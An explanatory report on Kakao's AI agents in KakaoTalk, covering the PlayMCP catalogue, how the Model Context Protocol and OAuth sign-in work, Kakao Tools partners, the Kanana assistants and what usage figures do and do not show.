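# Kakao's AI agents: PlayMCP and agents inside KakaoTalk

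## Kakao, KakaoTalk and the Model Context Protocol

Kakao is a South Korean internet company best known for KakaoTalk, the country's dominant messaging app. Since 2025 it has been adding AI agents to the app. These are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user by operating other services. In August 2025 Kakao also opened PlayMCP, a platform where developers register services for AI models to use. PlayMCP is named after the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and services.

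KakaoTalk had 49,677,000 monthly active users in South Korea in the third quarter of 2026, up 209,000 from a year earlier, according to company results reported by the news site iNews24 (정, 2026, *카카오, 3분기 매출 2조867억·영업익 2403억원⋯카톡 광고·커머스 성장*). South Korea has about 52 million people. The user figure covers the whole messenger, so it shows how many people Kakao's agents could reach, not how many use one.

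Kakao and its affiliates also run many of the services that an agent would need. KakaoMap finds places and routes. Gift lets a user buy a present and send it through a chat. Kakao Pay handles payments, Melon streams music, and KakaoTalk has a calendar. Fortune's *OpenAI partners with one of South Korea’s tech giants* (2025) noted that the group also owns an online bank and the country's largest taxi-hailing app. A rival would have to make deals with other companies before its agent could call a taxi and send a birthday present, while Kakao can start with its own services.

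KakaoTalk already earns money from shopping and advertising. In the third quarter of 2026, advertising, subscriptions and commerce on the messenger brought in 632.9 billion won of Kakao's 2.09 trillion won in revenue, and users bought goods worth 2.3 trillion won through Gift and the app's other shops. Kakao's AI services still lose money, and 정 puts their operating loss for the quarter at about 64 billion won, more than in the quarter before.

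### What Kakao wants from agents

A chatbot answers in text. It can suggest restaurants for a dinner and list the steps for booking one, but the user still has to check the calendar, open the map and reserve the table. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user of such a model as its "hands". An AI agent carries out the steps of a task itself by using outside services. The distinction is blurry, since a chatbot that looks up one address has used a service without doing much of a task. Kakao uses the word "agent" broadly, and in September 2025 it gave the name "Kakao Agent" to the link between ChatGPT and its own services.

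Kakao's chief executive, Shina Chung (Jeong Shin-a in some translations), set out the commercial case for the planned agent on an earnings call in February 2025. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Attaches Hyper-Personalized AI Across Talk, Shopping, and Maps*, she said the agent would handle complex tasks across Kakao's services as well as answer questions. She said people did little searching on KakaoTalk despite its enormous traffic, and she wanted to raise the time they spent in the app by more than 20%. She also said the service would have to make money, which she called a challenge.

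A month later she told the group's executives that Kakao had to compete with global technology companies on limited resources, and the group planned to link messaging, finance and transport through an agent platform, according to The Asia Business Daily's *15th Anniversary Kakao, Executive Workshop*. Kakao went further in September at its annual conference, if(kakao)25, where it announced a move from a mobile ecosystem to an "agentic AI ecosystem", in which people would reach other services through KakaoTalk's chat window (Kakao, 2025). In October, Chung's letter to shareholders said that outside companies' services would also connect to Kakao's platform as agents, according to The Korea Times' *Kakao to cut affiliates to 80 by year-end to focus on AI* (2025).

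Later, on the earnings call of 5 November 2026, she argued that a messenger suits this work. Other companies' agents, she said, have to ask for access to a user's email, calendar and messages before they know anything about that user, whereas KakaoTalk already holds years of conversations and relationships. On the same call, summarised in *카카오 "더 속도감 있게 AI 서비스 확대⋯매출 10% 이상 성장 달성 가능* (정, 2026), she accepted that Kakao's AI services had spread more slowly in 2026 than investors expected. Her argument is plausible, but old conversations help an agent only if users let it read them, so getting permission is a business problem for Kakao as well as a legal one.

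### How MCP works

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, introduced MCP in 2024. Before a common standard existed, a developer who wanted to connect several AI applications to one calendar service had to build a separate connection for each. With MCP, the developer writes one program, and any application that supports the standard can use it. The protocol's maintainers released the current version on 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits.

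In the official walkthrough from Model Context Protocol (2026), the host is the AI application that the user sees, such as Claude's desktop app, and it manages the model. An MCP server is a program that offers one service's functions, either on the user's machine or over the internet. The host creates a separate component, called a client, to communicate with each server, so a host that uses a map server and a calendar server runs two clients.

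A tool is a single function that the model can call, such as reading a calendar. A call goes like this:

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request.
2. The server returns its tools. Each has a name, a plain-language description of what it does, and an input schema, which sets out the inputs that the tool accepts and which of them it requires.
3. The host combines the tools from all its servers into one list and makes that list available to the model.
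4. When a tool fits the user's request, the model produces a call: the tool's name and the values for its inputs. The host intercepts the call, and the right client sends it to its server as a `tools/call` request.
5. The server runs the function and returns the result. The host passes the result to the model, which writes an answer or produces another call.

In this example, a user asks on a Monday whether Friday evening is free. The request and reply below follow the format in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), but they use an invented calendar tool and leave out the version details that every real request includes.

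```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "calendar_list_events",
    "arguments": { "date": "2026-12-11" }
  }
}
```

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "18:30 Dinner with Minji" }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The matching `id` shows which request the reply answers. The model can then answer that the user has a dinner at half past six. If the date had been in the wrong format, the server would have set `isError` to true and explained the problem in the text, so that the model could correct the date and try again.

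An agent repeats this exchange until the task is finished. Since the July 2026 version, the protocol has had no sessions, so a server cannot rely on an open connection to link one call to the next. For an order with several items and a payment at the end, a shop's server can instead return a basket number when the model starts the order, and the model includes that number in each later call.

Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation history, and each server receives only what it needs. In the example, the calendar server receives a date. However, the model fills in the inputs to the server and could include private information. The specification therefore recommends that applications show users the inputs before sending them.

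### Signing in with OAuth

The calendar server also needs proof that the user has agreed to the lookup. For this, MCP relies on OAuth, a long-established standard that gives an application limited access to an account "without handing out passwords or API keys", according to Descope, which sells sign-in software.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes the authorization sequence. The client sends a request with no credentials, and the server refuses it, ideally with a list of the permissions, or scopes, that the request needs. The client then opens a sign-in page on a separate authorization server. The user signs in and approves the access there, so the AI application never receives the password. The authorization server sends back a code, and the client exchanges it for an access token, which it attaches to each later request.

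The token covers only the scopes that the user approved, so an agent with permission to read a calendar cannot add an event until the application requests and receives a wider grant. The token also works only at the server it was made for, so a calendar token cannot be used at a payment service. Sign-in is optional in MCP, and a server that provides weather forecasts can do without it.

An agent's delegated scope is the set of actions and data that its user has authorized. OAuth can enforce the outer limit of that scope, but it does not determine when the agent should act. A token that permits purchases does so for as long as it is valid, even for purchases the user did not have in mind.

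### What MCP leaves to the application

The host decides when to ask the user for consent. The overview of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification includes the principle that hosts must obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, but the maintainers acknowledge on the same page that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

The consent principle is also not formally binding, because the specification gives words such as "must" their binding sense only in capitals, and the principle has "must" in lower case. The page on tools uses capitals for a weaker recommendation, that there SHOULD always be a person who can refuse a tool call and that applications SHOULD ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. Two messengers could therefore both comply with MCP even if one asked before every map search and the other paid for a taxi without asking.

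A service can add its own check by having its server request more input, such as confirmation of the price, before completing a call. The application asks the user, then sends the call again. This works only with applications that support such requests.

Adopting MCP leaves most questions about consent unresolved for Kakao. The company has to set the rules for the assistants it runs. When people use PlayMCP's tools from ChatGPT or Claude, how consent is handled depends largely on what OpenAI and Anthropic have built into those applications.

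### Two sources of models

MCP does not prescribe which model an application uses, and Kakao uses models from two sources. One is OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. Chung and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a partnership in Seoul on 4 February 2025. According to Kakao, OpenAI's models would power Kakao's planned Kanana assistant, services such as KakaoTalk would use OpenAI's technology, and Kakao's employees would get ChatGPT for their work. The most visible result is ChatGPT for Kakao, a version of ChatGPT inside KakaoTalk that initially ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 model.

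The other source is Kakao's own model family, also called Kanana. It includes Kanana Nano, a small model that runs on the user's phone and powers an assistant that makes suggestions during chats. Kakao chose to run it on the phone for privacy. The company says it does not store the conversation context on its servers, according to Bizhankook's *From Kanana to ChatGPT*.

Kakao uses the name "Kanana" for both its models and its assistants, but under the February 2025 plan, an assistant called Kanana was to run on OpenAI's models. A feature's brand therefore doesn't reliably show whose model it uses.

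Using two suppliers fits Chung's statement in August 2026 that competitiveness with agents depends on understanding what users want and connecting it to real actions, not simply on building superior models (Kakao, 2026). Money Today (2026) describes a similar business plan, in which Kakao puts an agent that knows its user inside KakaoTalk, then earns from advertising, commerce and subscriptions. Kakao is reorganising around that plan by splitting into two companies, Kakao AI and Kakao X, and was still working on the split in November 2026.

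### Timeline, February 2025 to December 2026

- 4 February 2025: Kakao and OpenAI announce their partnership.
- May 2025: Kakao begins a beta test of Kanana as a separate app.
- August 2025: Kakao opens PlayMCP in beta.
- 23 September 2025: Kakao presents ChatGPT in KakaoTalk and its on-device assistant, Kanana in KakaoTalk.
- 24 September 2025: Kakao (2025) outlines its strategy for PlayMCP, a planned tool marketplace called PlayTools, and AI safety.
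- October 2025: Selected users begin testing Kanana in KakaoTalk.
- 28 October 2025: Kakao launches ChatGPT for Kakao, with Kakao Tools to connect it to services such as KakaoMap and Melon.
- March 2026: Kakao reappoints Chung and aims to bring in a wide range of outside partners by the end of the year, according to Kakao.
- May 2026: Chung promises agents for all users from the second half of the year, The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Spring* reports.
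- 28 July 2026: MCP's maintainers release the current version of the protocol.
- 6 August 2026: Kakao announces plans for ordering, booking and paying through agents in KakaoTalk.
- August 2026: Kakao is preparing food orders inside chats with the delivery service Coupang Eats, Edaily reports.
- September 2026: Kakao and its partners present their plan for a government project to give every citizen an AI agent, Money Today (2026) reports.
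- October 2026: Kakao shows Kanana Space, an assistant that users can open anywhere in KakaoTalk.
- 5 November 2026: Kakao schedules a trial of Kanana Space for December.
- December 2026: Planned start of the Kanana Space trial, for people who signed up in advance.

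## PlayMCP: how it works, who has joined and what the usage figures show

PlayMCP is a public catalogue of MCP servers. Anyone with a Kakao account can try the servers in a chat on the site or use them from other companies' AI applications. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Launches Korea's First Open MCP Platform 'PlayMCP' in Beta*, the first tools came from Kakao itself: KakaoTalk's Chat with Myself, Talk Calendar, KakaoMap, Gift and Melon. Chat with Myself is a chat room whose only member is the user, useful for notes. Kakao later said it unveiled the platform in July 2025, but the public beta began on 13 August, when Financial News' *Kakao, First Domestic MCP Platform Beta Open..."Expanding AI Ecosystem* (2025) carried the announcement.

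### Registering a server

A developer runs the server separately and gives PlayMCP its internet address. The most detailed accounts of the process come from two developers, whose instructions appear in Glama's *korea-life-mcp* and Glama's *Meetup Coordinator MCP*, both pages in a directory of MCP servers. Put together, the steps are:

1. The developer puts the server online at a public address.
2. The developer checks it with MCP Inspector, a program that connects to a server and calls its tools one at a time.
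3. In PlayMCP's developer console, the developer enters the address and fills in a template with the server's name, description and tools.
4. The developer registers the server provisionally, adds it to a personal Toolbox and tries it in PlayMCP's AI chat.
5. The developer asks Kakao to review it.
6. After approval, the developer switches the listing to fully public.

The two tests catch different faults. Inspector shows whether a tool gives the right answer when called. In the chat, a model first has to choose the tool based on its description, so a tool that passes in Inspector can still go unused if its description is vague.

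It is less clear what Kakao's reviewers look for. The developer of korea-life-mcp, a set of small utilities for tasks such as counting working days, avoided outside data sources and look-ups of personal information, partly to make the review simpler, but this is only one developer's guess about what matters to Kakao. The two developers also disagree about when the review happens. Meetup Coordinator's developer says it comes before public listing, while korea-life-mcp's developer makes the server public after the Inspector check and expects a review only on entering a Kakao contest. Kakao may have changed the process between contests. Either way, public servers may not all have passed the same review.

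Being listed in the catalogue doesn't give a server access to KakaoTalk. Meetup Coordinator, for example, has six tools for organising a group outing, including ones that pick out the dates people can make and draft a message for splitting the bill. It works only on text the user pastes in, and its developer advises against pasting phone numbers, account numbers or real names.

### Filling the Toolbox

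At first, PlayMCP was mostly useful to developers. On 24 November 2025 Kakao (2025) added the Toolbox, which lets a user collect tools from the catalogue and use all of them in another AI application after signing in to Kakao once. The user logs in on the PlayMCP site and adds the tools there. The rest of the set-up depends on the application:

- In ChatGPT, the user turns on Developer Mode, registers the Toolbox as a custom MCP server by entering its address, and signs in with a Kakao account.
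- In Claude, the user opens Settings, links the Toolbox under Custom Connectors, and signs in the same way.

These were the instructions at launch, and few casual users were likely to turn on a setting called Developer Mode. Connecting PlayMCP to Claude has since become easier, because Anthropic's *PlayMCP* page in Claude's connector directory has a button for adding it.

A single sign-in is enough because the application connects to PlayMCP, which connects to the chosen servers. *PlayMCP*, an entry in the directory of another company, Obot, gives one fixed address for the whole Toolbox. This arrangement also puts a lot of access behind one sign-in. Kakao's sample requests include asking for today's schedule, gifts the user has received, and the songs the user played on Melon on the same day a year earlier. ChatGPT can't answer these from the web because the answers are in the user's Kakao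 account.

### One request, step by step

Another of Kakao's examples is the request "Send what you just told me to my KakaoTalk 'Chat with Myself'". Suppose ChatGPT has just written a packing list for a trip to Jeju, and the user has already connected a Toolbox containing the Chat with Myself tool. Kakao has published the request and its intended result. The steps in between follow from how MCP works and the Toolbox's single address.

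1. ChatGPT gets the list of tools in the Toolbox.
2. The user types the request. The model matches it to the Chat with Myself tool and works out that "what you just told me" means the packing list.
3. KakaoTalk has no access to the ChatGPT conversation, so the model copies the whole list into the tool's input.
4. ChatGPT may show the user the planned call and ask for approval.
5. ChatGPT sends the call to PlayMCP, along with the access token from the Kakao sign-in.
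6. PlayMCP uses the token to identify the account and passes the call to the server for KakaoTalk. Meetup Coordinator's developer describes the same arrangement from the other end, as a "downstream" server that PlayMCP calls.
7. The KakaoTalk server posts the list in the user's own chat and returns a result. PlayMCP passes the result back to ChatGPT, which tells the user that the list has gone through.

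The model doesn't have to choose a recipient, because the user is the only person in the chat. If it copies the wrong text, the user gets a useless note. A request like "Send a message to my parents" would be harder, because the model would have to find the right people and someone else would receive any mistake. Kakao used that request as an example in September 2025, but for a different product.

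### PlayTools and Kakao Tools

That product was PlayTools, a marketplace that Kakao announced six weeks after opening PlayMCP. Anyone with a Kakao account could register a server on PlayMCP, but the tools in PlayTools were to come from partners under agreements that Kakao said would ensure dependable quality. Kakao also offered to help partners with problems such as authentication and getting users to discover their tools. Users would add services such as Melon or KakaoBank to PlayTools, then call them from ChatGPT inside KakaoTalk or from external AI applications.

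When ChatGPT for Kakao launched a month later, its set of connected services was called Kakao Tools. Kakao seems to have split the PlayTools plan in two, with Kakao Tools for use inside KakaoTalk and PlayMCP's Toolbox for use everywhere else. The Claude connector fits this reading. In September 2025 Kakao was discussing an official connector for PlayTools, but Anthropic now lists one for PlayMCP. The split is an inference from what the products do, since Kakao didn't mention PlayTools when it announced the Toolbox.

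If the inference is right, the requirement for a partner agreement did not carry over to the Toolbox. People who connect the Toolbox to Claude can choose tools by any developer in the public catalogue, while Kakao Tools offers a smaller set selected by Kakao. It is not clear whether every outside developer in that set has signed a partner agreement.

Tools can move from PlayMCP, the open catalogue, into Kakao Tools, the selected set. 변 (2026), in *카카오 '플레이MCP' 서버 1년 새 31배 늘었다…에이전트 생태계 확장*, gives two examples, a server for school meals and another for school timetables. A parent can now ask about tomorrow's lunch inside KakaoTalk. These are modest examples because, judging by their names, both servers look up information, which is much easier to get right than placing an order.

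### Who has joined

Most of the well-known services already available are Kakao's own. OpenAI's late-2025 help page, *ChatGPT for Kakao*, lists four services in Kakao Tools: KakaoMap, KakaoTalk Reservations, Gift and Melon. For a booking or a gift, ChatGPT finds options, then gives the user a link to finish in Kakao's own service.

The best-known outside companies were still prospects in early 2026. The Asia Business Daily reported in February that Kakao planned to connect five of them to Kakao Tools: the beauty retailer Olive Young, the online fashion shop Musinsa, the department store The Hyundai, the property site Zigbang and the travel site MyRealTrip. Kakao said it was "collaborating with or reviewing partnerships with" them but didn't say which companies were in which group, so it is unclear whether any of the five had agreed to join.

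On 7 August 2025, days before PlayMCP opened, Kakao Pay (2025) presented a payment MCP, which connects AI agents to its payment system, and an Agent Toolkit for developers. The toolkit packages seven payment functions as tools, including ones to prepare, approve and cancel a payment and to check its status. Developers can build these into their own agents, so that a user can, for example, ask an agent to create a payment link for a 5,000-won coffee. In a live demonstration, Kakao Pay showed an agent creating links and cancelling payments. However, Kakao Pay did not mention PlayMCP, and Kakao did not name Kakao Pay among the platform's first tools, so the toolkit is not evidence that a Toolbox user can pay for things.

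| Service | Status |
|---|---|
| Chat with Myself, Talk Calendar, KakaoMap, Gift, Melon | Live on PlayMCP since August 2025 |
| KakaoMap, KakaoTalk Reservations, Gift, Melon | Live in Kakao Tools by late 2025, with links to finish bookings and purchases |
| Talk Calendar in Kakao Tools | Live since January 2026 |
| Kakao T taxis in Kakao Tools | Partly live in February 2026: a request for a taxi produced a shortcut to the Kakao T app |
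| School meals and school timetables | Live on PlayMCP and in Kakao Tools by September 2026 |
| Kakao Pay's payment MCP and Agent Toolkit | Presented to developers in August 2025, with no announced link to PlayMCP |
| Olive Young, Musinsa, The Hyundai, Zigbang, MyRealTrip | In talks or under review in February 2026 |

### The OpenClaw connection

In April 2026 Kakao added another way to use the Toolbox, through OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and instruct through a messaging app. DigitalToday describes a set-up quite unlike the one for ChatGPT. After the user agrees to share the data that the connection needs, PlayMCP generates a block of text. Once the user pastes it into the OpenClaw chat, the agent can use the servers in the Toolbox.

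Pasting a credential into a chat is risky because anyone who sees it could try to use it. Kakao therefore uses a token that works once and expires ten minutes after PlayMCP issues it. The time limit protects only the set-up. After OpenClaw connects, the user can end the connection from PlayMCP's settings menu.

### Contests and the planned marketplace

Kakao has used contests to attract developers. It held the first, MCP Player 10, in December 2025. In June 2026 it announced a second, Agentic Player 10, with support from the Ministry of Science and ICT. Entrants had to register their servers on PlayMCP by 14 July, according to DigitalToday's *Kakao to hold Agentic Player 10 competition to find AI services*.

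The prize money was small. The Asia Business Daily's *My AI Agent on KakaoTalk... Kakao Launches Agentic AI Contest* reports a total of 27 million won for ten teams, including 10 million for the grand prize and 1 million for each of seven silver awards. Access to KakaoTalk's users was probably the bigger attraction. Kakao planned to add the 20 finalists' services to Kakao Tools, let users vote from 31 August to 28 September, and announce the winners on 23 October based on the votes and experts' scores.

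Contest entries also had to run on Kakao's own cloud service, according to korea-life-mcp's developer. Ordinary registrations may not have to. Glama's *PlayMCP 등록 정보*, a registration sheet for a server that combines bookings from Airbnb, Naver and other platforms, lists an address on Railway, another company's hosting service. The sheet doesn't show whether Kakao accepted the server.

The science ministry chose Kakao and its affiliate Kakao Enterprise for a larger project, building a marketplace for AI agents, according to 박 (2026), in *카카오, 과기정통부 'AI 에이전트 마켓플레이스 개발 사업' 선정*. The government and the companies are together funding the budget of about 11 billion won, and the project runs until December 2027. Kakao aimed to open a first version by the end of 2026 and a second in 2027, with a studio for building agents.

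PlayMCP lists servers and tools, while the marketplace is meant to offer finished agents as well and handle payments to the people who make them. Kakao also promises stricter checks, under which every tool would have to pass a security review and a trial in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program can do little damage. It also plans to check for false output and to repeat checks after a tool goes live. These were plans in August 2026, and they don't describe the review that PlayMCP's existing servers went through.

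Kakao will have competition in South Korea. It was the first company there to open a platform of this kind, but 변 reports that Seoul's city government, Samsung SDS and LG CNS have since built platforms or services with MCP. The National Information Society Agency, the public body that manages the marketplace project, has too.

### What the counts show

PlayMCP had 15 registered servers in September 2025. By April 2026 it had about 200 from outside developers. The number passed 400 by August, and on 16 September 2026 Kakao counted 468 public servers, about 31 times as many as a year earlier. The September figures include Kakao's own servers and the April figure doesn't, but the growth is far too large for this difference to matter.

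Some of the growth probably comes from the contests, since each entrant had to register a server. It is unclear how many of those developers will maintain their servers after the contests end. A catalogue can also grow quickly even if few people use the servers in it.

Usage is harder to read. Over the month to mid-September 2026, the servers received an average of 109,325 calls a day. That works out as:

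109,325 calls ÷ 468 servers ≈ 234 calls per server per day

Calls could be spread very unevenly across servers, which the average would not show. If, hypothetically, ten popular servers took 90% of the calls, the other 458 would get about 24 a day each. Kakao appears to have the data to settle this. A developer's program on Glama that reads PlayMCP's catalogue collects monthly and total call counts for each server, but it has no fields for users, errors or completed tasks.

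The number of calls is also a poor measure of how many tasks users complete. Sending the packing list takes one call. Arranging a dinner might take one call to read the calendar, two or three to search the map and another to save the date, and the user might still give up at the end. A failed call and a successful retry may count as two. 변 notes that the total includes both tests and calls from working services, with no breakdown. Tests could make up a large share, since Kakao opened the platform as a place to experiment.

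Each person who uses a tool on a given day makes at least one call, so the total implies an average of at most 109,325 users a day. That is about 0.2% of KakaoTalk's monthly users in South Korea, and the true number is lower if people make several calls each or if many calls are tests. It is unclear whether the total includes calls that KakaoTalk users make through Kakao Tools.

The figures also do not show that usage has grown as fast as the catalogue. Kakao said daily calls were holding at around 100,000, but 변's report gives no call count from a year earlier, so growth in calls cannot be compared with the 31-fold rise in servers.

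## Agents inside KakaoTalk: what has launched and what has only been shown

Most KakaoTalk users will probably never open PlayMCP's catalogue. They come across Kakao's AI inside the messenger, where they can now use two assistants, ChatGPT for Kakao and Kanana in KakaoTalk. In October 2026 Kakao showed a third assistant, Kanana Space, and Kanvas, a tool for building agents. The table shows each product's status on 5 December 2026.

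| Product | What it is | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Kakao | ChatGPT inside KakaoTalk, connected to Kakao Tools | Live since October 2025 |
| Kanana in KakaoTalk | An assistant on the phone that makes suggestions during chats | Live; testing began in October 2025 |
| Kanana Space | An assistant that opens on top of any KakaoTalk screen | Shown on stage, with a closed test due in December 2026 |
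| Kanvas | A tool for building and running agents on a personal computer | On trial among Kakao's staff since late October 2026 |
| Space for agents | A place in KakaoTalk to reach agents from many makers | Planned for the first half of 2027 |

### ChatGPT for Kakao

A user taps the ChatGPT button at the top of KakaoTalk's chat tab and types a request. If the request needs a Kakao service, ChatGPT calls the matching tool and shows the result in the chat. At the launch, Kakao (2025) gave the example of a user asking for places near Hapjeong Station that sell croffles (croissant dough cooked in a waffle iron). ChatGPT calls KakaoMap and lists the cafés.

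The model doesn't always call a tool when it should. On its help page, OpenAI advises users to ask again with a neighbourhood, date or budget, or to tap the Kakao Tools button before typing.

ChatGPT stops earlier when a task involves money. For gifts and bookings, it provides a link where the user has to finish the task, much like the taxi request that led only to a shortcut. In February 2026, The Asia Business Daily also mentioned sending money to friends through Kakao Pay, but it did not describe a completed transfer.

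Since then Kakao has added partners and more places to use the service:

- In March, Kakao (2026) brought in outside companies, including Olive Young and Musinsa, and added "Home" and "MY" menus for managing the tools.
- On 16 June, Kakao (2026) launched a ChatGPT chatbot that users can add to a group or one-to-one chat, so they can ask it something without leaving the conversation.
- In July, Kakao (2026) made ChatGPT for Kakao available on personal computers.
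- In September, seven more partners joined Kakao Tools, among them Daiso Mall and Shinhan Card, according to Newsway's *카카오, '카카오툴즈' 외연 넓힌다* (2026).

It is less clear whether ChatGPT for Kakao can now complete a purchase. *카톡에서 면세 쇼핑한다"…신세계면세점, 카카오툴즈 입점* (김, 2026) reports that Shinsegae Duty Free, a Korean retailer, opened a tool in September that lets people shop by conversation alone. "Shopping" could mean paying for products in the chat or just finding them. In June, *카카오톡 큰 변화 온다···채팅방서 '챗GPT·숙소 예약'* (유, 2026) reported that an AI service for booking accommodation was also coming to KakaoTalk, but a planned service doesn't show whether purchases can be completed now.

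ChatGPT for Kakao can complete look-ups, such as a map search or tomorrow's school lunch, but for purchases it probably still takes the user to the right page and leaves them to finish. The best clue is from Kakao's earnings call in November 2026, where, according to 정, Chung spoke of sending gifts and transferring money as things AI would be able to do through Kanana Space. Investors were unhappy with the slow spread of Kakao's AI, so if ChatGPT for Kakao could already do both, she had a good reason to mention it.

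### Kanana in KakaoTalk

Kanana in KakaoTalk makes suggestions based on the user's conversations and can message the user unprompted, whereas ChatGPT for Kakao responds when the user asks it something. When Kakao presented the Kanana feature in September 2025, its suggestions were to cover schedules, reservations, purchases and looking things up.

Suppose two friends agree in a chat to have dinner on Friday at seven. Kanana Nano, the small model on the phone, reads the messages and has to recognise the plan and work out which Friday they mean. It can then offer to save the date, and the user can accept or ignore the offer.

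Kanana Nano has to infer whether anyone wants anything, which is harder than answering a request typed into ChatGPT, where the user has already said what they want. For example, "We should go to Jeju sometime" sounds like a travel plan but usually isn't one. The assistant has to make enough suggestions that people remember it exists, but not so many that they turn it off.

A tool-use benchmark would measure only part of this skill. It typically gives a model a request and checks whether the model calls the right function with the right inputs, so a model could score very well and still interrupt people at the wrong moments.

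Small models are also less capable of these judgements than large ones. Besides the privacy benefit, Kakao has a financial reason to accept that trade-off, since running a large model on every message from almost 50 million people would be very expensive. It generally plans to use models on the phone for requests that a phone can handle and to send harder ones to large models. Roh Byung-seok, who leads Kakao's foundation model work, summed up the policy in October 2026 as "don't use the largest model for every request" (Lee, 2026, *Kakao unveils Kanana Space as KakaoTalk expands into AI interface*).

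By September 2026 Kakao was trying to attract more users to the assistant and gave emoticons to people who signed up by the 14th, according to *카카오톡 AI가 먼저 말을 건다···챗GPT와 다른 길 가는 '카나나'* (유, 2026). The assistant was then reading the context of chats and offering relevant information before the user asked. 유 adds that Kakao hopes to make money by connecting these suggestions to orders, bookings and payments.

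### How many people use them

Kakao expects to have 10 million monthly active AI users by the end of 2026. Chung repeated that target on the November call and said more people were using the AI services already on the market, according to 박 (2026), in *정신아 "카카오 AI 전략, 답변→실행으로…12월 '카나나 스페이스' 시범 운영*. She also set a goal of more than 20 million daily users by 2030.

Compared with KakaoTalk's monthly users in South Korea in the third quarter, the 2026 target works out as:

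10,000,000 ÷ 49,677,000 ≈ 20%

That would be a large audience for services about a year old, but it is a forecast for all of Kakao's AI services combined. The reported results do not give separate figures for ChatGPT for Kakao and Kanana in KakaoTalk. It is also unclear whether a person who uses both is counted twice, or which features make someone an "AI user". If summaries are included, a person who taps a button once to catch up on a group chat could count the same as someone who asks ChatGPT for help every day.

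Monthly figures are also a poor measure of repeat use, because a monthly active user is usually anyone who has used a service at least once in the month. Better measures would be how many of the people who tried an assistant in September were still using it in November, or how many use it on a typical day. The 2030 goal uses a daily measure, which is more demanding. Measuring repeat use matters more because of the emoticon promotion, since a free gift can attract people who sign up and never return.

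Outside app trackers are unlikely to fill the gap, because they generally estimate how many people open an app and how long they spend in it. Both assistants are inside KakaoTalk, so these estimates don't distinguish people who use the assistants from people who only send messages. Counts of the separate ChatGPT app also exclude the version inside KakaoTalk.

### Kanana Space on stage

Kakao presented Kanana Space on 13 October 2026 at if(kakao)26, its annual conference. The user swipes the KakaoTalk screen with two fingers, and Ryan, a lion who is one of Kakao's cartoon characters, appears on top of whatever is open. Ryan now has a voice, and the assistant works by speech unless the user switches to text. Users can turn the gesture off or use a floating button instead.

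Kim Dae-nyeon, Kakao's head of design, gave the demonstration, which 안 (2026), in *지난주 아내가 뭐라 했더라?"…카카오, 새 AI 비서 '카나나 스페이스' 공개*, describes in detail. It included these requests:

- Asked about the day's schedule, the assistant found a request in the family chat to collect a child from daycare and gave a time to leave. It also suggested running clothes and a pace, based on the weather and recent exercise records.
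- It picked out the work-related messages from several unread chats and listed the decisions, the changes of schedule and the points that needed attention.
- Told to reply to one of the chats, it wrote a message and went on to the sending step.
- Asked what the user's wife had said the week before, it brought up their daughter's birthday and a request to buy a cake on the way home.

KakaoTalk has had a simpler feature since July, a "Chat Summary" button that summarises missed messages in a single chatroom. Kanana Space would work across chatrooms, separate work from everything else, and then act on what it found.

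The demonstration shows what Kakao wants the assistant to do and that the company could make it work at least once, on examples it had chosen, but not how often the assistant fails. Kim already knew the answer to the question about the wife, but a real user asks because they have forgotten, so they may not notice if the assistant finds the birthday and misses the cake. Real chats are also full of jokes, abandoned plans and messages that make sense only to the people in them.

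The closed test should provide better evidence. Kakao opened applications on the day of the presentation and said it would admit selected applicants gradually from December. As of 5 December, it was unclear whether any of them had access. 박 reports that Kakao plans to use testers' feedback to improve the service and to expand its user base in earnest in 2027. However, the testers will be people who chose to apply, so they may be more patient with mistakes than the average KakaoTalk user.

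The December version may also do less than the headlines suggest. In *15년간 세상 연결한 카톡, AI로 확장"⋯카카오, 신규 AI 서비스·대거 공개*, 정 (2026) lists the assistant's functions as sending messages, managing schedules, searching the web and changing KakaoTalk's settings. Orders, gifts, bookings and transfers are listed as later improvements. Chung's simplest example on the November call was making the text larger. Even this small change could help, because many people struggle to find a setting in a crowded app, and a mistake is easy to undo.

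### The bottled-water order

Kakao's main example of those later improvements is an order for bottled water. In 정's version it goes like this:

1. People in a chat mention that they need water at home.
2. The user opens Kanana Space and says, "Order some bottled water."
3. The assistant looks through the user's past orders and picks the water they bought before.
4. It applies any coupon that the user can use.
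5. It prepares the order up to the payment.
6. The user checks the order and approves it, a step that Kakao says it will require for payments.

Unlike a link to a shop, this would save the user having to search for the product, remember the brand or look for a coupon.

장 (2026), in *생수 떨어졌네" 대화 읽더니 주문 척척… 카톡 'AI비서' 된다*, reports the same example differently. There, the assistant responds to a remark that the water has run out by choosing the cheapest of the products the user has bought before, then orders and pays for it automatically. This conflicts with Kim's statement at the conference that users must approve payments themselves, so 정's version is probably closer to what Kakao intends.

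The two accounts also differ on which water to buy. Someone who had tried a cheap brand and disliked it would be annoyed to get the cheapest water instead of their usual one. The assistant would also need to get the quantity and delivery address right and notice if the price had doubled since the last order.

Small error rates add up over a task like this. As a hypothetical, suppose that the assistant has to get five things right (the request, the product, the quantity, the address and the coupon) and gets each right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct order is then:

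0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

Almost one order in four would contain a mistake. Users could catch many of these mistakes before paying, but only by reading the order carefully, which would use up some of the time the assistant saved. Kakao hasn't said how often its assistant gets such an order right, so the real error rate could be much higher or lower.

### Kanvas and the planned space for agents

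Kakao designs Kanana Space as a single assistant for everyone, while Kanvas lets users make their own agents on a personal computer. A user describes the agent they need, and Kanvas connects the tools and skills for the job. The agent keeps its memory on the computer and can repeat a task on a schedule. The user sets what the agent may do and checks in at important steps.

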